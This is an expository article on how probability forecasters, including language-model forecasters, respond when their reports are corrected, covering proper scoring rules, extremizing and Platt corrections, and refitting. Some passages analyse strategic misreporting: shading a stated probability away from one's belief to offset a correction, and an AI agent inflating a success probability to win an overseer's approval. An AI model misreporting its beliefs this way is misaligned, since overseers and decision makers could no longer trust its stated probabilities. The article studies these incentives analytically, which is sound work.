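# Incentives for Forecasters Who Expect Their Reports to Be Corrected

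## What does it mean for a forecaster to expect correction?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is. Weather services, tournament forecasters and AI systems produce forecasts for other people, who often change them before acting on them. These people may remove a known bias, blend in other opinions, or disregard the forecast. A forecaster who knows its forecast will be changed may no longer do best by reporting the probability it believes. Work on this problem draws on the theory of scoring forecasts, which began in meteorology, and on the economics of strategic communication.

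Language models supply a simple case. Asked for probabilities, they tend to hedge towards 50%: Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe models answering 0.6 where something like 0.85 was warranted. Their forecasting system therefore passes its probability through a fixed formula before anyone uses it. If the stated probability is r, the formula returns

g(r) = rᵃ / (rᵃ + (1 − r)ᵃ), with a = √3 ≈ 1.73.

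A forecast of 0.5 stays where it is, 0.6 becomes about 0.67, 0.7 becomes 0.81 and 0.8 becomes 0.92.

Suppose a model's own estimate of an event's probability is 0.70, and it can account for the formula when choosing what to state. If it states 0.70, its readers see 0.81. If it states 0.62, they see 0.70. The better choice depends on which number is scored. Under the Brier score, a squared-error penalty explained below, stating 0.70 adds an avoidable 0.0127 to the model's expected penalty if the formula's output is scored, and stating 0.62 avoids this. If the stated number is scored instead, shading to 0.62 raises the expected penalty by 0.0064.

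The formula can also be wrong for a particular forecaster. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same √3 correction to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search, and its Brier score got 1.7% worse. One likely explanation is that this forecaster hedged less, so the formula overcorrected. A forecaster that expected to be overcorrected would have reason to shade its answers.

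### Belief, report and corrected forecast

The forecaster is a person or an AI system. Its *belief* p is the probability it actually assigns to the event, and its *report* r is the probability it states. The report is honest when r = p. A *correction map* g turns the report into the *corrected forecast* g(r), which a decision maker acts on. *Pre-distortion* means changing the report in anticipation of a correction, as in the move from 0.70 to 0.62.

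Economists routinely distinguish a forecaster's belief from its report. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the two separate symbols because a forecaster can submit something other than what it believes. A language model's belief is partly an idealisation, since the same model can return different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Alur and colleagues found this variation large enough that they run ten forecasts per question. It still makes sense to ask whether a model's typical report differs from the probability that its evidence and reasoning support, and "belief" can refer to that probability.

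### Debiasing, aggregation and override

Corrections come in three kinds, and they give the forecaster different things to anticipate.

*Statistical debiasing* adjusts the number for a known tendency. The √3 formula is an *extremizing* correction, which pushes probabilities away from 50%, and its strength is fixed in advance. The more common practice is *recalibration*, in which an analyst uses the forecaster's past reports and their outcomes to fit a map from reports to corrected forecasts. Platt scaling, a standard form, multiplies the log odds of the report, ln(r/(1 − r)), by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back into a probability. The √3 formula is the case a = √3, b = 0. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds a separate offset for each source of questions, because its model tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction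 market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from the economic database DBnomics. Under such a map, the same report of 0.7 leads to different corrected forecasts depending on where the question came from. Each report also becomes part of the data used to fit later corrections, so a forecaster that shades its reports changes the corrections it will later face.

*Aggregation* combines the report with others. In a plain average of ten forecasts, moving one's own report by 0.10 moves the result by 0.01, and the result also depends on nine other forecasts that the forecaster may never see. The other reports can also be forecasts on related questions. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to reconcile logically related forecasts (a candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one). The model uses the reasoning behind each forecast as well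 as the probabilities, and it improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% for a version without the reasoning. When a correction uses the forecaster's written reasoning, that reasoning is in effect part of the report, and a forecaster could try to influence the correction through it.

*Override* changes what happens as a result of a report without changing the reported number. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an AI agent that reports the probability that its proposed action will succeed, and an overseer who then grants or withholds permission. They describe the overseer by an *approval rule*, which gives the chance of approval for every possible report. An agent that expects override has no biased number to compensate for, but its report must be high enough to win approval.

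### Why an uncorrected forecaster does best by being honest

A *strictly proper scoring rule* is a payment for accuracy whose expected value is highest only when the report equals the forecaster's belief. The usual reference for the definition is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). More generally, a mechanism is *incentive-compatible* when honest reporting is the forecaster's best choice. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the meteorologist Glenn Brier with first asking, in 1950, for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy first stated the general condition in 1956.

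Let y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The two most common scores, written as penalties so that lower is better, are

- Brier score: (r − y)²
- logarithmic score: −ln r if y = 1, and −ln(1 − r) if y = 0.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line. A forecaster with belief p expects to pay (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, and

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

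The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report. The other term is a square, which is zero at r = p and positive everywhere else, so reporting the true belief p is the only best choice. By the same identity, a scored number 0.113 away from the belief, as in the opening example, adds 0.113², or about 0.0127, to the expected loss.

For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty changes with the report at the rate (r − p)/(r(1 − r)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at r = p. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, set out the general pattern, in which this rate equals (r − p) times a weight w(r) for every differentiable proper score. The weight is constant for the Brier score and grows towards 0 and 1 for the logarithmic score. Reporting 0.50 when you believe 0.59 therefore adds as much to the expected Brier penalty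 as reporting 0.90 when you believe 0.99. Under the logarithmic score, the second misreport adds more than four times as much as the first. The size of these penalties matters once a correction, or a stake in the decision, gives the forecaster a reason to deviate, because only the score then keeps the report near the belief.

The proof assumes that r itself is scored and that the forecaster wants only the best expected score. It can fail if there is a single prize for the best score. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and another believes it has probability 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a probability above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. McCarthy also assumed that nobody involved could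 influence the event. That assumption fails for forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict, which Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) call performative forecasts in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

### Calibration and information

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. It is a property of a long run of forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that about 30% of the events a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 70% will not happen, and that no single failure is evidence of poor calibration.

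A calibrated forecaster may still tell its audience almost nothing. Take a town where it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster says 30% every morning. Another says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and it does rain on a tenth and on half of those days respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide about an umbrella. Their average Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.17. Meteorologists call the constant forecast climatological, and Waghmare and Ziegel give the standard way of separating the two virtues:

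expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty, the difficulty of the problem, is 0.21 for this town. Miscalibration is zero for both forecasters. Discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, is zero for the first and 0.04 for the second. The second forecaster could report 30% on both its 10% and its 50% days and stay calibrated. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, show that this kind of merging is what a strategic forecaster can still do in the long run while passing a calibration test.

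Calibration is also distinct from honesty, though some authors, including Lovén and Tarkoma, call a report calibrated when it equals the forecaster's belief. An honest forecaster with poor judgement is miscalibrated in the frequency sense, and recalibration is meant to help with that. But the decision maker sees only reports and outcomes, so they can't distinguish a forecaster who sincerely believes 0.9 when 0.8 would be right from one who correctly believes 0.8 but reports 0.9. The fitted correction is therefore the same for both, though only the exaggerator is likely to report differently if the correction changes.

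### What the reward is attached to

Most disagreements about whether forecasters will still report honestly when they expect correction arise from different assumptions about what they are rewarded for: the raw report, the corrected forecast, or the decision that follows.

If the reward is a strictly proper score on the raw report, later correction by the decision maker does not affect the reward, so honesty remains optimal. Most current training of AI forecasters uses such a reward. *AlphaBet* (2026), for example, rewards its forecasting agents with the negative Brier score of the probability they state, plus a term for correct formatting.

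If the score applies to the corrected forecast, the forecaster's best report is the number that the correction turns into their belief, p. With the √3 formula and a belief of 0.7, that number is 0.62.

Rewards that follow from the decision are harder to sum up, because their effect depends on whose interests the forecaster has at heart. Suppose the decision maker acts whenever the corrected forecast reaches 0.75, which takes a report of about 0.654. A forecaster who only wants the action will report something above 0.654 whatever it believes. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) notes that any decision problem generates a proper scoring rule, so if the decision maker takes reports at face value, a forecaster who shares the decision maker's gains and losses can do no better than report honestly. (It may do equally well with other reports, since every number on the same side of the threshold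 leads to the same action.) If the decision maker instead corrects reports with the √3 formula, even this forecaster has a reason to shade its report, so pre-distortion doesn't prove bad faith. If it believes 0.7, it would rather the action did not go ahead, but an honest report of 0.70 is corrected to 0.81 and triggers the action.

### Reasoning about a correction and being shaped by one

Some forecasters work out how the reward system works and deliberately adjust their reports. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a public comment by a forecaster in the top 1% of the platform CSET-Foretell on a question about antitrust suits against large technology companies. A positive resolution would bring him many points soon, but a negative one could come only years later, when he would probably no longer care about his score. His comment in effect explained why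 he had stopped reporting his true probability.

Training can produce a fitted report with no such reasoning. Reid and Williamson study *composite losses*, in which a fixed function transforms a model's raw output before it is scored. In logistic regression, the raw output can be any real number, a curve converts it to a probability, and the penalty depends on that probability. Training finds raw outputs that the curve converts to probabilities with a low penalty, without the regression anticipating the curve.

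The same thing could happen to a language model. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B by sampling eight answers to each question, scoring each stated probability against the outcome, and making the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If a developer scored g(r) in place of r, the same procedure would favour answers of 0.62 where the evidence supports 0.70, even if the model had no representation of the formula. But the best report under a score is only what training pushes towards, and the trained model may not reach it. Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper scores, all with the same best report, and the resulting forecasters had calibration errors from 0.043 to 0.095, although most scores were tested with only one training run.

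In the opening case, the formula acts after training, so training could not have taught the model to offset it. Alur and colleagues think the hedging probably comes from training on human feedback, which would make it an ordinary bias rather than pre-distortion. Changing the correction would help distinguish the cases. A forecaster that reasons about the formula can adjust as soon as it learns that √3 has changed to 1, whereas one shaped by training will keep reporting 0.62 until someone retrains it.

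### Distortions that can be undone

Compare two ways of misreporting the beliefs 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8:

- reports of 0.56, 0.62 and 0.69
- reports of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9

On the upper line, each belief produces a different report, so a decision maker who knows the pattern can recover the beliefs exactly, using the √3 formula. The lower line shows *pooling*, where forecasters with different beliefs give the same report. No later correction can separate those beliefs, because the reports are identical. The best a decision maker can do is replace a report of 0.9 with the average belief of the forecasters who give it.

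Recalibration results show that a one-to-one map preserves the information in a forecast. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling cut the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.146 to 0.129 and their calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034. The ranking measure, which scores how well the forecasts place events that happen above events that do not, stayed at 0.723. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports the same pattern across seven models, with the ranking measure never changing by more than 0.003. Recalibration lowered the Brier scores of the four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, so much of their apparently poor forecasting came from distorted probabilities, while their ranking of events was sound. The Brier scores of the three trained models improved by at most 0.007.

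A single incentive can produce both kinds of distortion. Suppose a forecaster is scored with the Brier penalty but also receives a bonus of 0.2 times its report. If its belief is p, its best report is p + 0.1, and the decision maker can recover p by subtracting 0.1. This works for beliefs up to 0.9. Above that, the best report is always 1, so the decision maker can't distinguish a belief of 0.92 from one of 0.99. Lovén and Tarkoma make the general point that a payoff rising linearly with the report causes no loss of information as long as the best report stays strictly between 0 and 1.

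## When does an expected correction change the best report?

Suppose a forecaster cares only about its expected score and knows the correction map g exactly. Suppose also that g is fixed, so today's report can't alter later corrections, and that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Then whether the forecaster should pre-distort its report depends only on which number the scorer uses.

### Scoring the raw report

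If the scorer uses the raw report r, the forecaster's expected penalty under a strictly proper rule S is

p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0).

The map g does not appear in this expression, so it can't affect which report minimizes the penalty. The honest report is the only best one, whether the decision maker then extremizes r, rounds it or ignores it. Turtel and colleagues trained their models under this arrangement, and on 965 held-out questions, training with each of their five scores improved both Brier score and calibration over the untrained model.

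### Scoring the corrected forecast

Now let the scorer use g(r). The expected penalty becomes

p·S(g(r), 1) + (1 − p)·S(g(r), 0).

Write q for g(r), and this is the ordinary expected penalty for a forecast of q. Strict properness makes it smallest at q = p and nowhere else. If g is one-to-one and can produce every probability from 0 to 1, exactly one report leads to q = p:

r* = g⁻¹(p).

Under any strictly proper score, the forecaster does best by applying the inverse of the correction to its belief and reporting the result, so that the corrected forecast equals the belief. Gneiting (2009) gives a more general version in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* and credits it to Osband (1985). If the scorer applies a one-to-one map to reports before scoring them, the best report becomes the inverse map applied to the quantity that was best without the map.

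The √3 formula multiplies log odds by √3, so the forecaster should divide their log odds by √3 before reporting. For example, a belief of 0.8 has log odds of ln 4, or about 1.386.

- If the forecaster reports 0.8, the formula raises the log odds to 2.401, a probability of about 0.917. The excess Brier penalty is (0.917 − 0.8)², or about 0.014.
- If it divides first, the log odds fall to 0.800, a probability of about 0.690. The formula turns a report of 0.690 back into 0.8, and there is no excess penalty.

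The same calculation for other beliefs gives:

| Belief | Corrected forecast after an honest report | Excess Brier penalty | Excess logarithmic penalty | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.669 | 0.0047 | 0.010 | 0.558 |
| 0.80 | 0.917 | 0.0137 | 0.067 | 0.690 |
| 0.90 | 0.978 | 0.0061 | 0.077 | 0.780 |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.0001 | 0.024 | 0.934 |

The best report is the same under both scores, but the penalty for reporting honestly differs. Under the Brier score, the incentive to pre-distort is largest at a belief of about 0.76 and nearly vanishes close to certainty, while under the logarithmic score it is still considerable at a belief of 0.99.

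All of this requires the forecaster to know how the scorer will treat its report. Gneiting simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price over 100,000 days to show what can go wrong otherwise. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean. Another always reported 0.05. The second had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median was less than half the mean. If the first forecaster had known how it would be scored, it could have reported the median and reduced its error to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either disclose the score beforehand or name the quantity they want and use a score that rewards it. A decision maker who asks for "your probability" but scores g(r) without saying so follows neither recommendation.

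### Link functions in machine learning

Machine learning often uses inverse maps. For composite losses, Reid and Williamson call a function ψ the *link* and use its inverse, ψ⁻¹, to convert a model's raw output v to a probability. The correction map g corresponds to ψ⁻¹, so the best raw output is ψ(p).

Their rate formula for proper scores carries over, with the converted output in place of the report. The expected loss changes with the raw output at the rate

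(ψ⁻¹(v) − p) × (a weight that is never negative).

For a strictly proper loss, the expected loss falls as the converted output approaches p and rises once it passes p. A learner that knows nothing about the link can therefore find the best output for a single question by taking small steps that reduce the expected loss. Reid and Williamson caution that the total loss over many questions can lack this shape. Whether language models find the output that converts to p in practice is an empirical question.

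Logistic regression can produce raw outputs that aren't probabilities without misleading its users, because they know which curve to apply. If they apply the wrong one, they can get the wrong probability. For example, the exponential loss, common in a family of methods called boosting, assigns a raw output v a loss of e^(−v) if the event happens and e^v if it does not. For a belief of 0.8, the best raw output is half the log odds, or 0.693. The matching inverse link, 1/(1 + e^(−2v)), converts this to 0.8, while the more familiar logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), converts it to 0.667.

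A developer can also introduce a correction without meaning to. *Focal loss* is a variant of the logarithmic penalty that gives less weight to cases the model already predicts well, and a parameter γ sets how much less. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, consider 100 identical training cases, of which 80 are positive. A proper loss leads the model to output 0.8, while focal loss with γ = 2 leads it to output about 0.62. They prove that focal loss is equivalent to applying a fixed one-to-one map that raises confidence, then scoring the result with a proper loss. Applying the map to the model's output therefore recovers 0.8. The map is very close to multiplying log odds by 0.95γ + 0.85, so focal loss with γ at about 0.93 has nearly the same effect on a model as scoring it through the √3 formula.

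### Who the raw report misleads

Pre-distortion harms people who read the raw report as a probability, but not those who see only the corrected forecast. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026), which studies models that handle credit card complaints, includes a simple decision that can illustrate this. An unnecessary escalation costs c and a missed one costs 1 − c, so staff should escalate when the probability that it is needed exceeds c. If c is 0.75 and the forecaster believes the probability is 0.8, escalating has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and not escalating has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Someone who reads the raw report of 0.69 as a probability will not escalate, and so loses 0.05 on average. Pre-distortion would also mislead a researcher who ranks forecasters by the accuracy of their raw reports, or a colleague who averages those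 reports with others.

Raw outputs are occasionally better than corrected ones. Neural networks trained with the ordinary logarithmic penalty tend to be overconfident on new data, and Komisarenko and Kull argue that the underconfidence from focal loss roughly cancels this. They cite earlier experiments in which models trained with focal loss often needed almost no further correction, whereas models trained with the logarithmic penalty needed their log odds divided by between 1.5 and 3.

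An analyst can check whether to trust raw or corrected forecasts, without knowing anyone's beliefs, by scoring both on the same questions. The part of the Brier score that reflects the questions' difficulty cancels, so the difference between the scores estimates how much closer one set is to the true probabilities. In a test by Alur and colleagues, the √3 formula lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, so the corrected forecasts were closer. Yuan and colleagues instead found that correction worsened the score by 1.7%, or about 0.0025.

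### Clipping, rounding and shrinking

The inverse result needs a map that is one-to-one and covers every probability. Many practical corrections fail one of these conditions.

Some users *clip* forecasts, replacing anything above 0.95 with 0.95 and anything below 0.05 with 0.05. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that clipping can improve the expected logarithmic score when some outcomes in a dataset are wrong, because a confident forecast scores very badly if the outcome is recorded incorrectly. If a share η of yes outcomes and the same share of no outcomes are recorded incorrectly, the best report for a forecaster who believes p is η + (1 − 2η)p, which protects against the same errors while still giving different reports for different beliefs. Under clipping, a forecaster who believes 0.98 can do no better than a corrected forecast of 0.95, which any report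 from 0.95 to 1 produces. An honest report is still among the best, but the forecaster has no incentive to distinguish 0.96 from 0.99.

A map that shrinks every forecast towards 50% does more damage. Let g(r) = 0.1 + 0.8r, which is one-to-one but never goes above 0.9. A forecaster who believes 0.8 can report 0.875, which is corrected to 0.8. One who believes 0.95 would need to report 1.0625, which is above the maximum of 1, so its best report is 1, as it is for every belief from 0.9 upwards. Honest reports would have distinguished those beliefs, so the attempt to compensate for the correction destroys information.

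Whether rounding changes the best report depends on the score. Suppose the decision maker rounds reports to the nearest tenth. Under the Brier score, the tenth nearest the forecaster's belief has the lowest expected penalty, so the honest report is still a best report. Under the logarithmic score, an honest report of 0.97 is rounded to 1.0, which has a 3% chance of an infinite penalty. The forecaster should instead report slightly less than 0.95, so that it is rounded to 0.9. The belief at which 0.9 becomes a better final report than 0.8 also shifts, from 0.85 to about 0.855. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) shows that when only finitely many reports are available, the beliefs that share a best report form the cells of a power diagram. For a single probability, these cells are adjacent intervals, and the score determines where they meet.

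Some scores produce these effects without any correction. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, note that under the absolute error |r − y| the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. If the penalty is instead |r − y|^α, with α greater than 1, each belief has its own best report, which the forecaster finds by dividing the belief's log odds by α − 1. They derive this for forecasts of a whole distribution, which amount to a yes-or-no question at every threshold. At α = 1 + √3, a belief of 0.8 leads to a report of 0.69, the same shading that the √3 formula induces under the Brier score.

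Their proposed repair, *properization*, replaces each report with the best report for someone who holds the reported belief, and scores the replacement. This makes an honest report optimal in both cases, and uniquely optimal when the exponent α is above 1. With the absolute error, the repaired score only counts how often the forecaster was on the wrong side of 50%, so a forecaster who believes 0.99 has no reason to prefer reporting 0.99 to reporting 0.51.

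### Rewards that depend on both numbers

A company might pay a forecaster partly for the accuracy of its published reports and partly for the accuracy of the corrected forecasts. Give the raw report a weight of 1 − w and the corrected forecast a weight of w, and let the correction be a straight line, g(r) = a + br with b positive. Under the Brier score the forecaster minimises

(1 − w)(r − p)² + w(a + br − p)².

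Setting the derivative to zero gives

r* = [(1 − w)·p + wb²·(p − a)/b] / [(1 − w) + wb²],

provided this lies between 0 and 1. The best report is a weighted average of the honest report, p, and the fully pre-distorted one, (p − a)/b. The weight on the second contains b² because a steep correction magnifies any error in the report.

Suppose a forecaster believes 0.8, the weights are equal, and the correction is g(r) = 1.5r − 0.25, which multiplies a forecast's distance from 50% by 1.5. Full pre-distortion would mean reporting 0.70. The compromise is to report about 0.73, which is corrected to about 0.85, so neither number equals the belief. The √3 formula has no equally simple solution, but the numerical solution for the same weights and belief is a report of 0.74 and a corrected forecast of 0.86.

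In the straight-line example, a decision maker who knows the weights can still recover the belief from the compromise report r as 0.5 + 1.3(r − 0.5), as long as the scorer keeps using the original g. The same is true for any smooth, increasing g if the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1. Lovén and Tarkoma work back from reports to beliefs in the same way for bonuses added to a score.

Yuan and colleagues trained their reconciling model on a related mixture. About a third of its loss was the Brier score, another third was the squared distance from an earlier forecast, and the rest penalised logical inconsistency. Ignoring the inconsistency penalty, the best output is almost exactly halfway between the probability the evidence supports and the earlier forecast. If the evidence supports 0.8 and the earlier forecast was 0.6, the best output is about 0.70.

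### Random corrections

If a coin toss decides whether the decision maker applies the √3 formula before scoring, the forecaster's best report is again 0.74, because the problem is the same as when r and g(r) have equal weight.

Uncertainty about the strength of a correction leads to extra shading. Let g(r) = 0.5 + b(r − 0.5), where the forecaster knows only the probabilities of different values of b. Under the Brier score its best report is

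r* = 0.5 + (p − 0.5) × (mean of b)/(mean of b²),

again provided the result is a possible report. With b certain to be 1.5, a belief of 0.8 leads to a report of 0.70. If b is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the average correction is the same but the best report falls to 0.68, because errors cost more when the correction is strong. Noise that is zero on average and independent of the report has no such effect. It adds a constant to the expected Brier penalty and leaves honesty optimal.

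Randomness can restore an incentive for honesty that a fixed rule removes. Suppose the decision maker reduces each report to a yes or a no at a known threshold c, and scores that answer with the penalties from the complaints example. If c is 0.75, a forecaster who believes 0.8 has no reason to prefer reporting 0.8 to 0.99. If the decision maker instead draws c at random from the whole range between 0 and 1 after receiving the report, any misreport risks producing the wrong answer, because c may fall between the report and the belief. Reid and Williamson's formulas show that the average penalty under a uniform draw is exactly half the Brier score, so the honest report is the only best one. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) uses a similar method for forecasters who report a range, such as "between 0.6 and 0.8", which the decision maker must reduce to one number. Under a fixed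 rule such as taking the midpoint, many ranges give the same result. The paper constructs a score that draws the rule at random, and proves that the honest report is the only best one if the draw covers every rule in the class it considers.

### Secret and misjudged corrections

There is more reason to keep a rule secret when the people being judged have different aims from the judge. Researchers in *strategic classification* study people, such as loan applicants, who alter their data to get a favourable decision. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), applicants don't know the lender's rule but share beliefs about what it might be. The paper finds that revealing part of the rule can make decisions more accurate, since it can help qualified applicants pass without telling unqualified ones enough to do the same. But a forecaster scored on g(r) and the decision maker both want the corrected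 forecast to match the forecaster's belief, so hiding g from the forecaster gains nothing. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes the "price of opacity", the difference in prediction error between a hidden rule and an open one. For a forecaster who believes 0.8 and doesn't suspect the √3 formula, the corresponding figure is the 0.014 calculated earlier.

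Such secrets are also hard to keep. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) repeats a warning from the field's founding paper that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. A forecaster may need only one result to work out the correction. Suppose it reports 0.80, the event happens, and it receives a Brier penalty of 0.0069. The square root of the penalty is 0.083, so the scorer must have used 0.917. If the forecaster knows that the correction multiplies log odds, it can calculate the multiplier, 1.73.

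Until then it has to guess. If it expects a multiplier of â and the true one is a, the corrected forecast has the belief's log odds multiplied by a/â. With a belief of 0.8 and a true multiplier of √3:

- expecting 1.5 gives a corrected forecast of 0.832
- expecting 2 gives 0.769.

Each mistake worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.001, less than a tenth of the loss from ignoring the correction, so even a rough guess at the correction is worth acting on. Compensating for a correction that never comes does more harm, because the scorer then uses 0.69, which worsens the expected score by 0.012.

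If a single forecaster guesses the correction wrongly, its reports are distorted, but different beliefs still lead to different reports, so a decision maker who knew the guess could recover the beliefs. When many forecasters guess differently, a report of 0.69 might come from someone who believes 0.8 and expects the correction formula, or from someone who believes 0.69 and has never heard of it. If the decision maker can't tell the two apart, no single correction of 0.69 will be right for both.

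## Does being corrected or tested on a past record keep a forecaster honest?

So far the correction map g has stayed fixed while the forecaster responded to it. Analysts usually refit the map as outcomes come in, but if the scorer uses the corrected forecast, this doesn't push a forecaster who shades its reports back towards honesty. We first assume that the forecaster has no stake in any decision and cares only about its score.

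### Refitting a correction to past reports

Suppose the forecaster's beliefs are calibrated, so that events it gives a probability of p happen with frequency p. It reports through a *code* s, a strictly increasing rule that turns a belief p into a report s(p). An analyst with a long record works out how often events happened after each report. Every report of r comes from the belief s⁻¹(r), so the fitted map is

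g(r) = s⁻¹(r).

A forecaster scored on g(r) does best by applying the inverse of the map to its belief, which gives

r* = g⁻¹(p) = s(p).

This is the code it was already using, so the next batch of outcomes agrees with the map, refitting produces the same map, and neither side has a reason to change.

This argument holds whichever code the forecaster started with. A forecaster whose belief is 0.8 might report 0.80 under an honest code, 0.69 under one that divides log odds by √3, or 0.94 under one that doubles them. The fitted map turns each of these reports into 0.8, so the corrected forecasts and their scores are the same in all three cases. Honest reporting is one of infinitely many self-consistent arrangements, and the record of reports and outcomes gives the forecaster no reason to return to it.

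Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove a version of this recovery for two agents who see different parts of a problem and take turns sending probabilities. An agent's report may be too extreme or too mild, and it may lean towards the previous agent's report. A predictor that receives the current and previous reports, and is trained on outcomes with a strictly proper loss, recovers the agent's actual probability. The proof assumes unlimited data and covers any distortion that is one-to-one for any given previous report.

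Their experiments also show that recalibration can improve results for reasons that have little to do with decoding. Pairs of language models solved mazes together, and calibrators fitted on 100 other mazes at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds of messages. But the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, the calibrator did about as well as a crude rule that replaced the model's forecast with even odds on down and right whenever the model favoured up or left. For GPT-5, the calibrator did slightly better than the rule. Shi and colleagues note that calibration cannot help if the reported probabilities carry little information.

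### How a correction goes stale

The forecaster's code can drift because the analyst estimates the correction map from a finite record, with some error. The forecaster inverts the map as estimated, and the next refit starts from the code that results. In Platt scaling with no offset, for example, the analyst multiplies the reported log odds by a number a. A forecaster who expects this divides their log odds by a before reporting, so the next estimate is a times one plus a new sampling error. If that error is typically 5%, and each refit uses only the reports made since the last one, the multiplier will typically have moved about 25% from its starting value after 25 refits.

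The corrected forecasts stay accurate to within about one refit's error, while the raw reports become less and less usable as probabilities. Drift can also destroy information if forecasters round to whole percentages. At a multiplier of 0.25, forecasters with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9 both report 100%.

A refitted correction can also fail to improve anything if the forecaster's beliefs are wrong and it trusts them more than the correction. For example, the forecaster might believe the probability is 0.9 on questions where the event happens 80% of the time.

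1. It starts by reporting 0.90. The analyst sees 80% of these events happen and maps 0.90 to 0.80.
2. The forecaster still believes 0.9 and wants the corrected forecast to be 0.9. Under a Platt map fitted to the first record, that takes a report of 0.970.
3. Events after a report of 0.970 also happen 80% of the time, so the analyst now maps 0.970 to 0.80, and the forecaster moves to 0.996.

In every period the corrected forecast in use is 0.9, which costs 0.01 in expected Brier score, exactly as if there were no correction. Each map fits the previous period's reports and is out of date when the analyst applies it. The forecaster could end the cycle by learning from its record that its 0.9s happen 80% of the time. (A stake in the decision can also make reports escalate, for different reasons.)

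A correction map becomes out of date as soon as the reward changes. Suppose a forecaster has been dividing its log odds by √3 because it is scored on the corrected forecast, and the scorer then switches to scoring the raw report. When the forecaster believes 0.8, it now reports 0.8, and the old map turns this into 0.917. An analyst would typically need about 50 resolved questions on which the forecaster reported 0.8 before the gap between 0.917 and the observed frequency reached two standard errors. Many questions take months to resolve, so the wrong correction could stay in use for a long time.

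### The √3 correction on two AI forecasters

Forecasters who don't know about a correction can also improve until they no longer need it. Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. Before correction, the plain average of ten forecasts per question had a Brier score of 0.1140. The researchers fixed the strength of the correction in advance, fitted it on the other questions in the same set, or fitted it on an older benchmark.

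| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same question set | Fitted on an older benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |
| No correction | 0.1140 | – | – |

Log-odds extremizing averages the ten forecasts' log odds and then multiplies the result by √3, whereas the method in the Platt row averages the probabilities first. Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing map, so it is the most flexible method here.

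Every correction improved the score, but those fitted to data helped much less when the data came from other questions. Platt scaling improved the score by 0.0069 when fitted on the same question set and by 0.0036 when fitted on the older benchmark. For isotonic regression, the gains were 0.0043 and 0.0006, which suggests that the most flexible map had fitted details that did not carry over. The fixed multiplier of √3, which Alur and colleagues took from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting the benchmark, did nearly as well as the best fitted map. The best multiplier for this forecaster was higher, though, at 2.27. For human superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, it was 1.72.

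Yuan and colleagues found that correcting GPT-5.1's forecasts with √3 made them worse, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Their appendix describes the input as an "ensemble mean", but 0.1517 is the score of a single run per question. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417. The two tests therefore corrected different kinds of forecast, and they also used different models and questions.

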